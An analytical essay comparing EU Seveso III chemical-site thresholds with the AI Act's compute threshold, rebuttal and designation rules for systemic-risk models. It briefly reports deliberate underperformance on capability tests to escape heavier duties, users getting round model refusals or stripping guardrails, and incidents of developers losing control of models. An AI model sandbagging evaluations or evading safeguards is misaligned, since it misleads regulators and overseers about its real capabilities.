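The rule matters mainly for sites close to a threshold. For example, a site might hold 49.5 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia and 150 kilograms of chlorine. With the lower-tier quantities of 50 and 10 tonnes, the sum is:

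49.5/50 + 0.15/10 = 0.99 + 0.015 = 1.005

This puts the site in the lower tier, but the chlorine is only 1.5% of its qualifying quantity. If the cylinders are kept where they could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site, the operator leaves them out of the sum. The sum then falls to 0.99, and the Directive does not apply to the site.

Ignoring a substance reduces the sum by at most 0.02, so the rule cannot help a site that is well above the threshold. The percentage also depends on the tier. 300 kilograms of chlorine is 3% of the lower-tier quantity but only 1.2% of the upper-tier quantity of 25 tonnes, so an operator could ignore it only when checking whether the site is upper-tier.

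### Sites below the qualifying quantities

The Commission can impose the obligations tied to the compute threshold on a single AI model below it, but it has no equivalent power over a single chemical site below the qualifying quantities. To cover such a site, it would have to propose legislation to lower a quantity or add a substance, and the change would apply to every site.

This is partly because national authorities, not the Commission, supervise chemical sites. They inspect the sites and can shut down any whose safety measures are seriously deficient. Nine member states reported using this power in 2019–2022, on 67 sites in total. But the power applies only to sites that the Directive covers.

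The Commission's 1994 draft of Seveso II would have imposed heavier duties on some sites with smaller quantities. National authorities would have identified groups of neighbouring sites where an accident was more likely and whose combined quantities reached the upper-tier threshold. Every site in such a group would have had to produce a safety report, even if its own stock was too small to require one. The Council adopted a weaker rule, requiring the operators of such sites to exchange information and take account of the combined hazard.

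Seveso III keeps this approach to "domino effects", where an accident at one site triggers another nearby. When an authority identifies a group of sites where this could happen, their operators must also cooperate in informing neighbouring sites outside the Directive. A small chemical store next to a refinery may therefore receive information about the refinery's hazards without having duties under the Directive itself.

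Member states can adopt stricter rules than Seveso III under their own law. The EU adopted the directive under Article 192(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns environmental policy, and Article 193 permits stricter national measures in this field. These measures must be compatible with the EU treaties, and the member state must notify the Commission of them. A country could therefore require a safety report from a site with nine tonnes of chlorine beside a school, or set a lower threshold for all its chlorine stores.

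The recitals confirm that a member state could also keep stricter rules for a substance after the EU had excluded it, so a company with sites in several countries might still have duties in some of them. But national law cannot relax the Directive. A member state that considers the warehouse harmless must still apply the upper-tier duties, apart from the limited relief described above.

### Reserving exclusions to Parliament and Council

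One argument for requiring legislation is equal treatment, since an exclusion in EU law at least starts from the same rule in every member state. When the Commission proposed Seveso II in 1994, it reported that national measures under the first Seveso directive had led to different levels of protection. Exemptions for individual sites could have had a similar effect. One authority might have accepted a type of packaging that another rejected, leaving companies under the stricter authority with higher costs.

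However, this argument does not settle whether exclusions should need legislation, because a delegated act excluding a substance would also have applied throughout the EU. The stronger reason is that legislation allows more scrutiny. Parltrack's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances* records that Parliament or Council would have had two months to object to a delegated act, or four with an extension. Under the legislative procedure, they can examine the Commission's assessment for longer and add conditions to the exclusion. The extra scrutiny matters because the assessment involves judgements about which accidents are foreseeable and how much damage is acceptable, and people living near the sites may reasonably want elected representatives to make those judgements.

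Requiring legislation also keeps the list stable. Operators invest in equipment and authorities plan land use around sites according to what the Directive covers, so frequent changes would be expensive for both. But the same requirement makes a mistaken exclusion harder to reverse. If an excluded substance later caused a serious accident, the Commission could not restore it to Annex I by itself, although member states could impose their own rules in the meantime.

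The main argument against requiring new legislation is delay. Seveso III took about 18 months from proposal to adoption, and member states did not have to apply it until June 2015. An amendment for one substance would be much simpler, but the Commission would first have to complete its assessment, and most member states would probably have to change their national law afterwards. A delegated act would have shortened only the stage between those two, when the amendment is adopted.

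Delay is costly because the operator's duties continue during the procedure. A site that comes under the Directive after a reclassification has one year to notify the authority and write its prevention policy. If it is upper-tier, it also has two years to produce a safety report. An exclusion that takes three years would arrive after the operator had paid for all of these and would save only the cost of later updates, inspections and emergency planning.

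Parliament and Council could have set detailed criteria themselves and let the Commission apply them, as the committee proposed. This would have reduced the delay while keeping some control in their hands. It would have suited clear technical cases, such as a substance brought into the Directive by an unexpected reclassification. It would have worked less well for cases that depend on how much harm counts as a major accident, because the 1998 criteria do not specify this and the Commission would have had to decide it case by case.

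## How a provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk

The provider of an AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can ask the Commission to exempt the model from the heavier duties by arguing, under Article 52(2) of the AI Act, that it presents no systemic risk. The operator of a chemical site cannot use such an argument, called a rebuttal, to leave a Seveso tier. A successful rebuttal requires no new legislation and affects no other model. However, the provider has to submit it early, often before the model exists, and the Act is unclear about exactly what the provider must disprove.

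### Notification and rebuttal under Article 52

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a). The provider must do so without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. In practice, the compute threshold usually triggers the notification. The Commission asks for the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the provider arrived at it.

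The two-week notification period can start before training does. The Commission expects providers to estimate compute before pre-training, the long stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. A provider must notify if the estimate is above the threshold. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, because later fine-tuning could push the total above the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the relevant part of the preamble, explains that early notice helps the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, prepare for them. Early notice matters most for models that the provider plans to release as open source, since safeguards are harder to add after release.

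Under Article 52(2), the provider may present its arguments "with its notification". The article offers no later opportunity, so a provider that notifies without arguments seems to lose the chance to make them. Recital 112 uses the slightly looser phrase "in the context of that notification", which might cover documents sent soon afterwards, but a provider would be unwise to rely on this.

The provider's arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and must demonstrate that, "exceptionally", the model presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The last phrase means that the provider has to point to something about its own model, and cannot simply argue that 10^25 FLOP is too low or that compute is a poor measure of danger.

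The word "exceptionally" suggests that Parliament and Council expected few rebuttals to succeed, but it doesn't limit how many can. If training becomes cheaper and many unremarkable models exceed the threshold, many providers could have the same good argument, and it would be odd for the Commission to reject one because it had already accepted others.

Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject the provider's arguments if it concludes that they are not sufficiently substantiated and that the provider has been unable to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The model then counts as a model with systemic risk. The article does not mention accepting the arguments, although a power to reject them presumably implies a power to accept them.

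Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to file but sets no deadline for the Commission, which can take months to answer. Under the article, the Commission's silence does not count as acceptance. A provider that never received an answer could use the general remedy in EU law, which is to call on the Commission to act and then sue it for failing to do so.

### What counts as evidence

The Commission filled many of these gaps in its July 2025 guidelines. The consultation draft had not covered notification in detail, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the download page for the guidelines, has no later version. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively,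 but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Most of the evidence concerns what the model can do. The European Commission wants to see the capabilities that the model has achieved or that the provider expects, including benchmark results, which are scores on standard tests. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
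- the number of training examples and how the provider selected and processed the data;
- the training techniques;
- the types of input and output;
- the tools the model is expected to use, and how much text it can take in at once.

These details can reveal abilities that a benchmark score does not show. For example, a model that gets mediocre results on written questions may be able to do much more once it can search the web and run its own code.

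The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, so a provider whose model is only slightly behind the leaders would probably fail. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so a provider has a stronger case for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 10^26.

Neither the Act nor the guidelines say what score would make a model one of the most advanced. One possible method comes from Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's position. They suggest testing each model on a set of benchmarks, which could include science questions, competition mathematics, programming and machine-learning tasks. The results are then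 combined into a single score. In outline, a model has high-impact capabilities if:

w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + … ≥ T

Here b is the model's score on each benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few factors that explain most of the differences between models. T is a threshold based on the performance of a chosen reference model. A model that does badly on individual benchmarks would not need to take the rest.

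Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model for illustration and left the enforcement authority to choose the actual one. That choice would matter more than the statistics, because a stronger reference model would let more providers argue successfully that their models pose no systemic risk. They also recommended updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months.

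Developers normally want high benchmark scores to attract customers, but in a rebuttal a low score brings lighter duties. A provider might therefore use weak prompts or withhold tools from the model during testing. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose measures against such deliberate underperformance, and the Commission can compare the scores in the notification with those in the provider's advertising.

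The European Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for a rebuttal. If a provider trains its model to refuse questions about weapons, filters its answers and monitors its users, the Commission still considers the model to pose systemic risks, which the provider must continuously assess and mitigate. The safeguards can help the provider fulfil its duties under Article 55 but cannot remove them. The same is true of good containment at a chemical site under Seveso III.

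A practical reason for this position is that users can sometimes get round a model's refusals, and anyone who has an open-source model can retrain it. Recital 110, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces beside Article 51, lists the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk.

It is not always clear whether a measure is a safeguard or a characteristic of the model. For example, a provider might remove virology papers from the training data so that the model never learns the material. This is a measure against misuse, which suggests that it should not count in the provider's favour. But it also affects what the model can do, and the Commission lists data curation as relevant to capability. The guidelines do not address this case. A provider would have the best chance if it could show by testing that the model lacked the dangerous capability and that a user could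 not easily restore it.

### Duties while the Commission decides

Filing a rebuttal does not suspend the provider's duties. The heavier duties apply once the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a). In its FAQ, the European Commission equates this with crossing the compute threshold. If a developer plans to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady rate, the model crosses the threshold halfway through training. Orrick points out that the guidelines do not explain in any significant detail how the duties apply during development, before a model is on the market.

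The heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. Even a provider with an excellent case must evaluate the model, assess its risks and secure it while it waits. The Commission has no deadline, so the provider might do much of this work before learning that it was unnecessary.

Before deciding, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision, hear its comments and give it access to the file, subject to confidentiality. The Commission must give reasons in its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the provider's arguments.

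The Commission's acceptance of a provider's argument is less final than an exclusion under Seveso III, which only new legislation can reverse. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information it gave turns out to be substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then replace the acceptance with a rejection. It can also designate the model later under the separate criteria in Annex XIII.

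### Capabilities or systemic risk

Article 51(2) presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, but a provider contesting its classification under Article 52(2) has to demonstrate that the model presents no systemic risk. It is unclear whether the provider can succeed by disproving the capabilities, or whether it has to accept them and disprove the risk.

A provider can argue that if compute is only evidence of high-impact capabilities, showing that the model lacks them should rebut the presumption. The definition in Article 3(65) supports this argument because it limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A model without those capabilities therefore cannot present a systemic risk in the Act's sense, however much harm it might do in other ways.

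Several commentators tie the classification to a model's capabilities. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), a French legal study, treats high-impact capabilities as the key criterion. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that a model above the line is presumed to have these capabilities "and thus" to pose systemic risk. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge expects providers to contest the classification based on the model's capabilities. These sources offer limited support because none of the passages deals directly with the mismatch between the two articles.

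The wording of Article 52(2), by contrast, suggests that the provider must argue about risk rather than capabilities. It applies to the provider of a model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities. Read literally, it means that the provider has already accepted that its model is among the most advanced and must now show that the model still presents no systemic risk. The recitals also support treating risk as the issue. Under recital 111, crossing the compute threshold creates a presumption that the model is one with systemic risk, whereas Article 51(2) presumes only that it has high-impact capabilities. Mishcon de Reya's copy of recital 112 has the same effect as recital 111.

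Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, give the fullest argument that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk. They divide the definition of systemic risk into three elements: the risk must be significant, for example for public health or fundamental rights; it must be specific to high-impact capabilities; and it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning into the products and services that others build on the model. They argue that if capabilities were sufficient, a model that posed no systemic risk because its guardrails were near-perfect would still face the heavier duties simply because it was advanced.

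Recital 111 supports their conclusion but also poses a problem for it. It says that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with such capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks". This comes close to treating high capabilities as sufficient for systemic risk. But if they always were, the literal wording of Article 52(2) would offer providers an argument that could never succeed.

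The European Commission avoids the problem by allowing both arguments. A provider may show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission regards this as suitable where the presumption is not well founded for that model. A provider may also argue that a highly capable model presents no systemic risk for other reasons. The choice between the two makes a difference only for some models:

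| Model above 10^25 FLOP | If the provider may disprove capabilities | If the provider may disprove systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Far less capable than the leaders | Can succeed | Can succeed, because systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities |
| As capable as the leaders, with near-perfect guardrails | Fails | Could succeed according to Hacker and colleagues, but the Commission rejects safeguards as grounds |
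| As capable as the leaders, but unable to cause serious harm for another reason | Fails | Can succeed in principle |

A model that fits the last row is hard to think of, and the Commission gives no example. Limited reach does not by itself rule out systemic risk, because the definition also covers risks that affect the Union market through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security or rights. If a company sold a leading model to only five customers, but one of them could use it to attack a power grid, the small number of customers would do little to support the company's argument.

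A provider would have a stronger case with a model that matches the leaders in mathematics and scientific writing but has almost no ability in biology, chemistry or computer security. It would have to show that these gaps were real and lasting, and that the model posed no serious risk of another kind, such as large-scale manipulation. The Commission might also decide that a model with such large gaps lacks high-impact capabilities. In most realistic cases, then, the provider will have to argue about the model's capabilities.

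The Commission's approach seems the most sensible one available. Read literally, Article 52(2) would force the provider of a weak model to accept that the model was among the world's best before asking for relief. A court could still disagree about details, particularly the exclusion of safeguards. The Act requires the provider to rely on the model's "specific characteristics", and a provider could claim that these include refusals trained into the model.

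### Filing before the model exists

A provider that notifies before training has no model to test, so its evidence has to be a forecast. The Commission allows for this and mentions benchmark results predicted by scaling analysis. To predict these results, a developer trains several smaller models by the same method, measures how performance improves with compute, and extends the trend to the planned model.

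Hobbhahn and colleagues describe earlier research in which three underlying factors explained 97% of the variation in benchmark results between language models. These factors gave a measure of capability that rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points. If S is the capability score and C is training compute, the trend is:

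S = a + b × log₁₀(C)

For example, suppose a developer's test models score 40 at 10^23 FLOP and 50 at 10^24, a gain of 10 points for each tenfold increase. The planned model will use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 20 times as much compute as the larger test model, or 1.3 on the logarithmic scale:

S = 50 + 10 × 1.3 = 63

If the most advanced models score 80, the planned model is forecast to fall 17 points short. To catch up, it would have to gain about 23 points per tenfold increase instead of 10. But if the most advanced models score only 65, a gain of 11.5 points would be enough, and results from two test models could not rule that out. A forecast may therefore be adequate only for a model that will clearly score well below the most advanced ones.

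Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that predicting capability from scaling laws is still "elusive". Better data, later stages of training and new tools can each make a model more capable at the same compute, and the provider may not have settled these when it files. Carey (2025) goes further in *Regulating Uncertainty*, arguing that high-impact capabilities can only be determined once a model is on the market or developers have interacted with it. He bases this on recital 111, which states that the full range of a model's capabilities could be better understood at that stage. An earlier assessment remains possible, but the recital makes it harder for a provider to meet a standard as high as "manifestly".

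Early filing also puts the provider at a disadvantage because the Commission compares its model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. If training and preparation for release take nine months, the most advanced models may be well ahead of the provider's model by the time it is released, and the provider would then have a stronger case.

The provider cannot wait for better evidence, because the two-week period starts as soon as it knows that the model will cross the threshold. It might be able to add test results when it comments on a draft rejection. The guidelines do not confirm that the Commission would consider them, but the right to be heard would mean little if the Commission ignored relevant new facts.

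Errors in a forecast also have unequal consequences. A provider whose rebuttal was accepted must notify the Commission again if the finished model turns out stronger than predicted. But if the Commission rejects a rebuttal and the model turns out weaker than predicted, Article 52 gives the provider no express right to a new decision. The reassessment procedure in Article 52(5) covers only models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. The Commission could presumably reconsider a rejection voluntarily.

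### A model of GPT-4's scale

Outside estimates put the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. GPT-4 is now far behind the leading models. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 on this index, and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167. The gap of about 41 points is large, though the ratio of the scores is not meaningful because the scale has no natural zero.

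A company that released a new model today with the same compute and abilities as GPT-4 should have a strong rebuttal. The test compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the European Commission accepts that their level will change over time. The new model would also be weaker than GPT-4o, the later model that Hobbhahn and colleagues used for illustration. The new model's compute would not count heavily against it, since twice the threshold is a fairly small excess.

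The company could make the same case if the Commission required proof that the model posed no systemic risk. A model like GPT-4 can write misleading articles and produce biased answers, but so can many other models. Hacker and colleagues conclude that, under the Act as it stands, a risk counts as systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. This helps the company's case, though they criticise the rule because an older model can do widespread damage even if newer ones are no worse.

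The strongest counterargument is that "most advanced" has no fixed boundary. It could mean the best model, the best five or everything a leading developer released in the past year. Carey calls the definition recursive because it defines models by comparison with other models, not by a particular ability or danger. A model as weak as GPT-4 should fall outside any reasonable version of the group, but one with a score of 155 would be harder to classify.

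The Commission might also object that a model is not "exceptionally" free of systemic risk if it is an average one among dozens just above the threshold. The provider's better answer is that the exception concerns the mismatch between a model's compute and its capabilities, not how many other models have the same mismatch. If that mismatch became normal, the Commission would have good reason to raise the threshold, as France and Germany were already urging, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

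In practice, few companies would use 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model no better than GPT-4. Developers now have better data and training methods, so the same compute should produce a much more capable model. A provider therefore has to measure or forecast what its own model can do, and can't rely on GPT-4's score just because the two models used similar compute. The rebuttal may still succeed, but the gap will be smaller than the one between 125.8 and 167.

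A model may be among the most advanced when its provider notifies the Commission, but newer models may later overtake it. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem" and expect such models to lose their classification although their risks have not changed. They may not lose it, however, because the provider had to file its rebuttal with the notification, when the model was still too advanced for the argument to succeed, and Article 52 provides no later opportunity. The older model could remain subject to the heavier duties although an identical new model would escape them.

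The transition period for models on the market before 2 August 2025 could instead help providers that wait. If it also postpones notification, as the general wording suggests, a provider could notify an old model in 2027 and compare it with the much stronger models available by then. It would have a better argument than a provider that had notified the same model in 2025.

### Models that are not general-purpose

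Articles 51 and 52 apply only to general-purpose AI models, so a provider whose model can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks does not need a rebuttal, whatever the model's training compute. That provider has none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models, although other parts of the Act may apply to a product that uses the model.

The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to transcribe speech. If transcription is all it can do competently, it is not a general-purpose model, even though it meets the rule of thumb for one by exceeding 10^23 FLOP and producing text. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or repair damaged pictures, and about a model that generates music from written prompts.

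All these examples are below 10^25 FLOP, but the same reasoning applies above it. A transcription model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would still do only one thing. Crossing the compute threshold creates a presumption about how capable a general-purpose model is, but does not make a narrow model general-purpose.

Unlike a provider rebutting the presumption of systemic risk, a provider that considers its model too narrow to be general-purpose does not have to notify the Commission, wait for a decision or comply with the heavier duties in the meantime. The consultation draft of the guidelines would have presumed, subject to rebuttal, that models above a lower compute figure were general-purpose. Orrick notes that the final guidelines dropped this presumption and describe the test as an "indicative criterion". A provider can therefore decide for itself that its model is narrow, but the Commission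 may disagree and can fine a provider that should have notified.

For this exit, a provider has to show that its model has few abilities, even if it is the best in the world at one of them, whereas a rebuttal has to show that the model is less capable than the leading models. *A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation*, another study for the Commission, proposes measuring models in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A transcription model might do well on parts of comprehension but have almost no ability to reason about numbers.

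The argument that a model is not general-purpose is much less useful for a language model offered for a narrow use. A bank might train a model on a broad range of internet text and then offer it only for questions about mortgages. The Commission treats broad language training as a sign of generality and counts the provider's later fine-tuning as part of the same model's lifecycle. The model could probably still write essays and computer code if someone removed the restrictions. To fall outside the general-purpose category, it would have to lack those abilities, and a restricted interface would not show that.

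The definition can also leave out a dangerous model. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, used about 10^24 FLOP. It doesn't generate ordinary language or pictures, so the rule of thumb suggests that it is not general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, because it could help with some of the steps towards a biological weapon. Under the guidelines, a model that fails the rule of thumb can exceptionally count as general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. But it is hard to decide whether predicting, designing and modifying proteins are distinct tasks or variations on one. If they are variations on one, the Commission cannot designate ESM3, however dangerous it may be.

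## How the Commission can designate a model below the threshold

The provider of a model below 10^25 FLOP has nothing to notify or rebut, but the Commission can still impose the heavier duties by designating the model. The Commission must consider seven criteria, but the Act does not set their weights.

### Capabilities or impact

In the European Commission's current text, Article 51(1)(b) covers a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" high-impact capabilities. The Commission decides whether a model fits this description using the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 52(4), the Commission "may" designate a model, so it can decide not to designate one that qualifies. The Commission also has no deadline.

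The word "or" suggests two kinds of case. A model might match the most capable models despite being trained with less compute, or it might be weaker than they are but affect the EU market as much. As an example of the second case, half of Europe's hospitals might use software that runs on a cheap, mediocre model, and a single flaw in the model could cause errors in all of them.

The second kind of case is legally uncertain. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the hospital model's provider could argue that its model presents no such risk, however many people depend on it. The Commission could reply that the word "impact" would add nothing to Article 51(1)(b) if only highly capable models qualified. Both arguments have support in the text, and the Court of Justice would have to choose between them. The Commission would have a stronger case for designating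 a model that is both highly capable and widely used.

The Commission also has to find out that such a model exists. Providers of general-purpose models must record the number of parameters, training data, compute and energy use in their technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. Annex XIII lists much of the same information for the Commission to consider. But many open-source models below the threshold are exempt from this duty, so the Commission may have to rely on published material or send the provider a formal request for information. It can also learn about a model from others. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has launched a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models.

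### Models that a provider failed to notify

The last sentence of Article 52(1) separately allows the Commission to designate a model with systemic risk "of which it has not been notified" if it becomes aware of the model. The Commission's guidelines apply this power to providers that breached their duty to notify. The typical case is a model above 10^25 FLOP whose provider did not notify the Commission.

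| | Article 52(4) | Last sentence of Article 52(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model | Below the threshold, but equivalent to the leaders in capabilities or impact | Above the threshold, but not notified |
| Basis for the decision | Annex XIII criteria | High-impact capabilities under Article 51(1)(a) |
| Breach by the provider | None | Failure to notify, for which the Commission may fine it |
| Start of the heavier duties | When the Commission informs the provider | When the model met the condition |
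| Reassessment under Article 52(5) | Available | Not available |

The starting dates can make a large difference. Suppose a model crosses the threshold in March and the Commission discovers it in November. The provider has then breached the heavier duties for up to eight months, as well as failing to notify the Commission. If the Commission instead designates a model below the threshold in November, the provider has no such duties for the earlier months.

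The Commission has to use Article 52(4) and Annex XIII to designate a model below the threshold. Read alone, the last sentence of Article 52(1) could also cover such a model, since its provider will not have notified the Commission, but it does not apply because that provider had no duty to notify.

### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII, in the text that the Council of the European Union published in 2024, lists these criteria:

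- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
- (c) training compute, which the Commission may also infer from the estimated cost, time or energy use of training;
- (d) the types of input and output, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities for each type;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do;
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach;
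- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Recital 111 of the AI Act calls for "an overall assessment" of the seven criteria. A model therefore does not have to meet all of them, and a low figure for one does not rule out designation.

Criteria (a) to (c) measure what went into the model, and they overlap, since a model with few parameters and little data will also have used little compute. The Commission should not treat them as three separate reasons against designation. Data quality is a separate consideration, because a developer that selects its training text well can get a more capable model from the same compute. This is one way a model below the threshold can catch up with models above it.

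Criterion (d) is meant to compare a model with others that handle the same kinds of input and output. A video model might be among the best in the world at generating video and still score zero on a programming test. The criterion also covers unusual inputs and outputs, such as biological sequences. It would therefore apply to protein-design models such as ESM3, but only if they are general-purpose models.

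Criterion (e) comes closest to measuring capability directly. Besides benchmark scores, the Commission considers how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how easily it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use. A model that can plan a long task and run its own code may deserve more concern than one that gets the same score on written questions but can't do those things.

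Criterion (f) contains the Act's other quantity-based presumption. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The presumption settles only this criterion, not whether the model has high-impact capabilities or presents systemic risk, and the Commission must still consider the other six criteria.

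The figure of 10,000 is low for a market with more than 30 million businesses. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, also uses 10,000 business users, but it requires a platform to have 45 million monthly end-users in the EU as well. The wording "made available to" makes the figure even easier to reach. If a cloud company with 10,000 registered business customers adds a new model to its catalogue, the model arguably reaches the figure before anyone has used it.

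For open models, the same criterion may be too hard to meet. A business can download an open model and run it on its own computers without registering with anyone, so a model that 50,000 European companies use could have no registered business users. The Commission could still find that such a model has high impact, but would have to prove this from other evidence, such as download figures or surveys.

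Criterion (g) sets no number and does not specify whether users outside the EU count, or whether someone who registered once and never returned counts the same as a daily user. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, released six external studies to support the work on classifying models, including one on reach as a criterion for systemic risk.

Under Article 52(4), the Commission can specify and update all these criteria by delegated act. It could, for instance, define a registered user or set a benchmark score. It has no such power over Annex I of Seveso III.

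### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Commission can designate a model without outside advice, but the AI Act also set up a scientific panel that can warn it about models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts, whom the Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms. If suitable candidates apply, each country in the EU or the wider European Economic Area (EEA) has one to three members on the panel. Nationals of these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel.

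The European Commission lists 60 members, of whom 49 are nationals of EU or EEA countries. Most work in universities. The list includes the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal for measuring high-impact capabilities with a combined benchmark score. The members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

Panel members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. These rules protect the panel from the influence of companies more than from that of the Commission, which appoints the chair, helps run the secretariat and can dismiss members who no longer meet the conditions. One member, Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. These ties to the Commission could give the panel better information,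 but may also make members less likely to press for a designation the AI Office does not want.

The panel can issue a qualified alert on either of two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. It must have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. Suspicion is enough, so the panel does not have to complete the full Annex XIII assessment. The alert must give at least:

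- a point of contact at the provider;
- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons;
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself.

Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. This is odd, because an alert that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 is the one most directly about classification. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats either kind of alert as a possible route to designation. The difference probably has little practical effect, since the Commission could use the evidence from an Article 51 alert to designate the model on its own initiative.

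A simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting against, unless the panel's own rules allow a silence procedure, which counts members who do not object as agreeing. Any member can start preparing an alert, but the European Commission's rules provide payment only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so an expert who investigates a model on their own initiative would apparently not be paid.

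The panel may find evidence harder to get than votes, because it cannot require a provider to hand over anything. If one-third of the members agree, the member leading a task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request information from the provider, but the AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. For a model below the threshold, the panel may therefore have to rely largely on public tests, at least at first.

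The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. It can ask for more information, in which case the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives. Within the two weeks, the Office decides whether to request documents from the provider, evaluate the model or ask for safety measures. Before taking any of these steps, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. If it decides to take none of these steps, it closes the alert. The two-week limit does not apply to designation, which could follow months later or not at all.

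The Commission could not have received an alert during the first ten months in which the heavier duties applied, because the panel did not exist yet. The Commission accepted applications for the panel until September 2025 and appointed its members on 1 June 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* lists model classification as part of the panel's work.

The panel first met before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. At a special meeting on 9 October, it discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information about such incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. These are among the largest developers, whose models are the least likely to need designation from below the threshold. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European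 Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, and was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk and other subjects.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It published enough figures to show how a leading model can stay below the threshold. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard approximation, with active parameters only, gives:

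C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold, but would count arithmetic the model never performed.

The hardware figures support the lower estimate. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which are similar in arithmetic speed to the H100. In the Commission's worked example, 10^25 FLOP takes 5.6 million hours, so at that rate DeepSeek used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The results of the two methods differ by half, but both are well below the threshold.

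The designation rules did not yet apply in December 2024, so applying Annex XIII to DeepSeek-V3 is a historical exercise:

| Criterion | DeepSeek-V3 at release | For or against designation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion active | Unclear, because the Annex does not specify which number counts |
| (b) Data | 14.8 trillion tokens | For: about as much as the largest open models of the time |
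| (c) Compute | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, at a reported cost of $5.6 million | Against |
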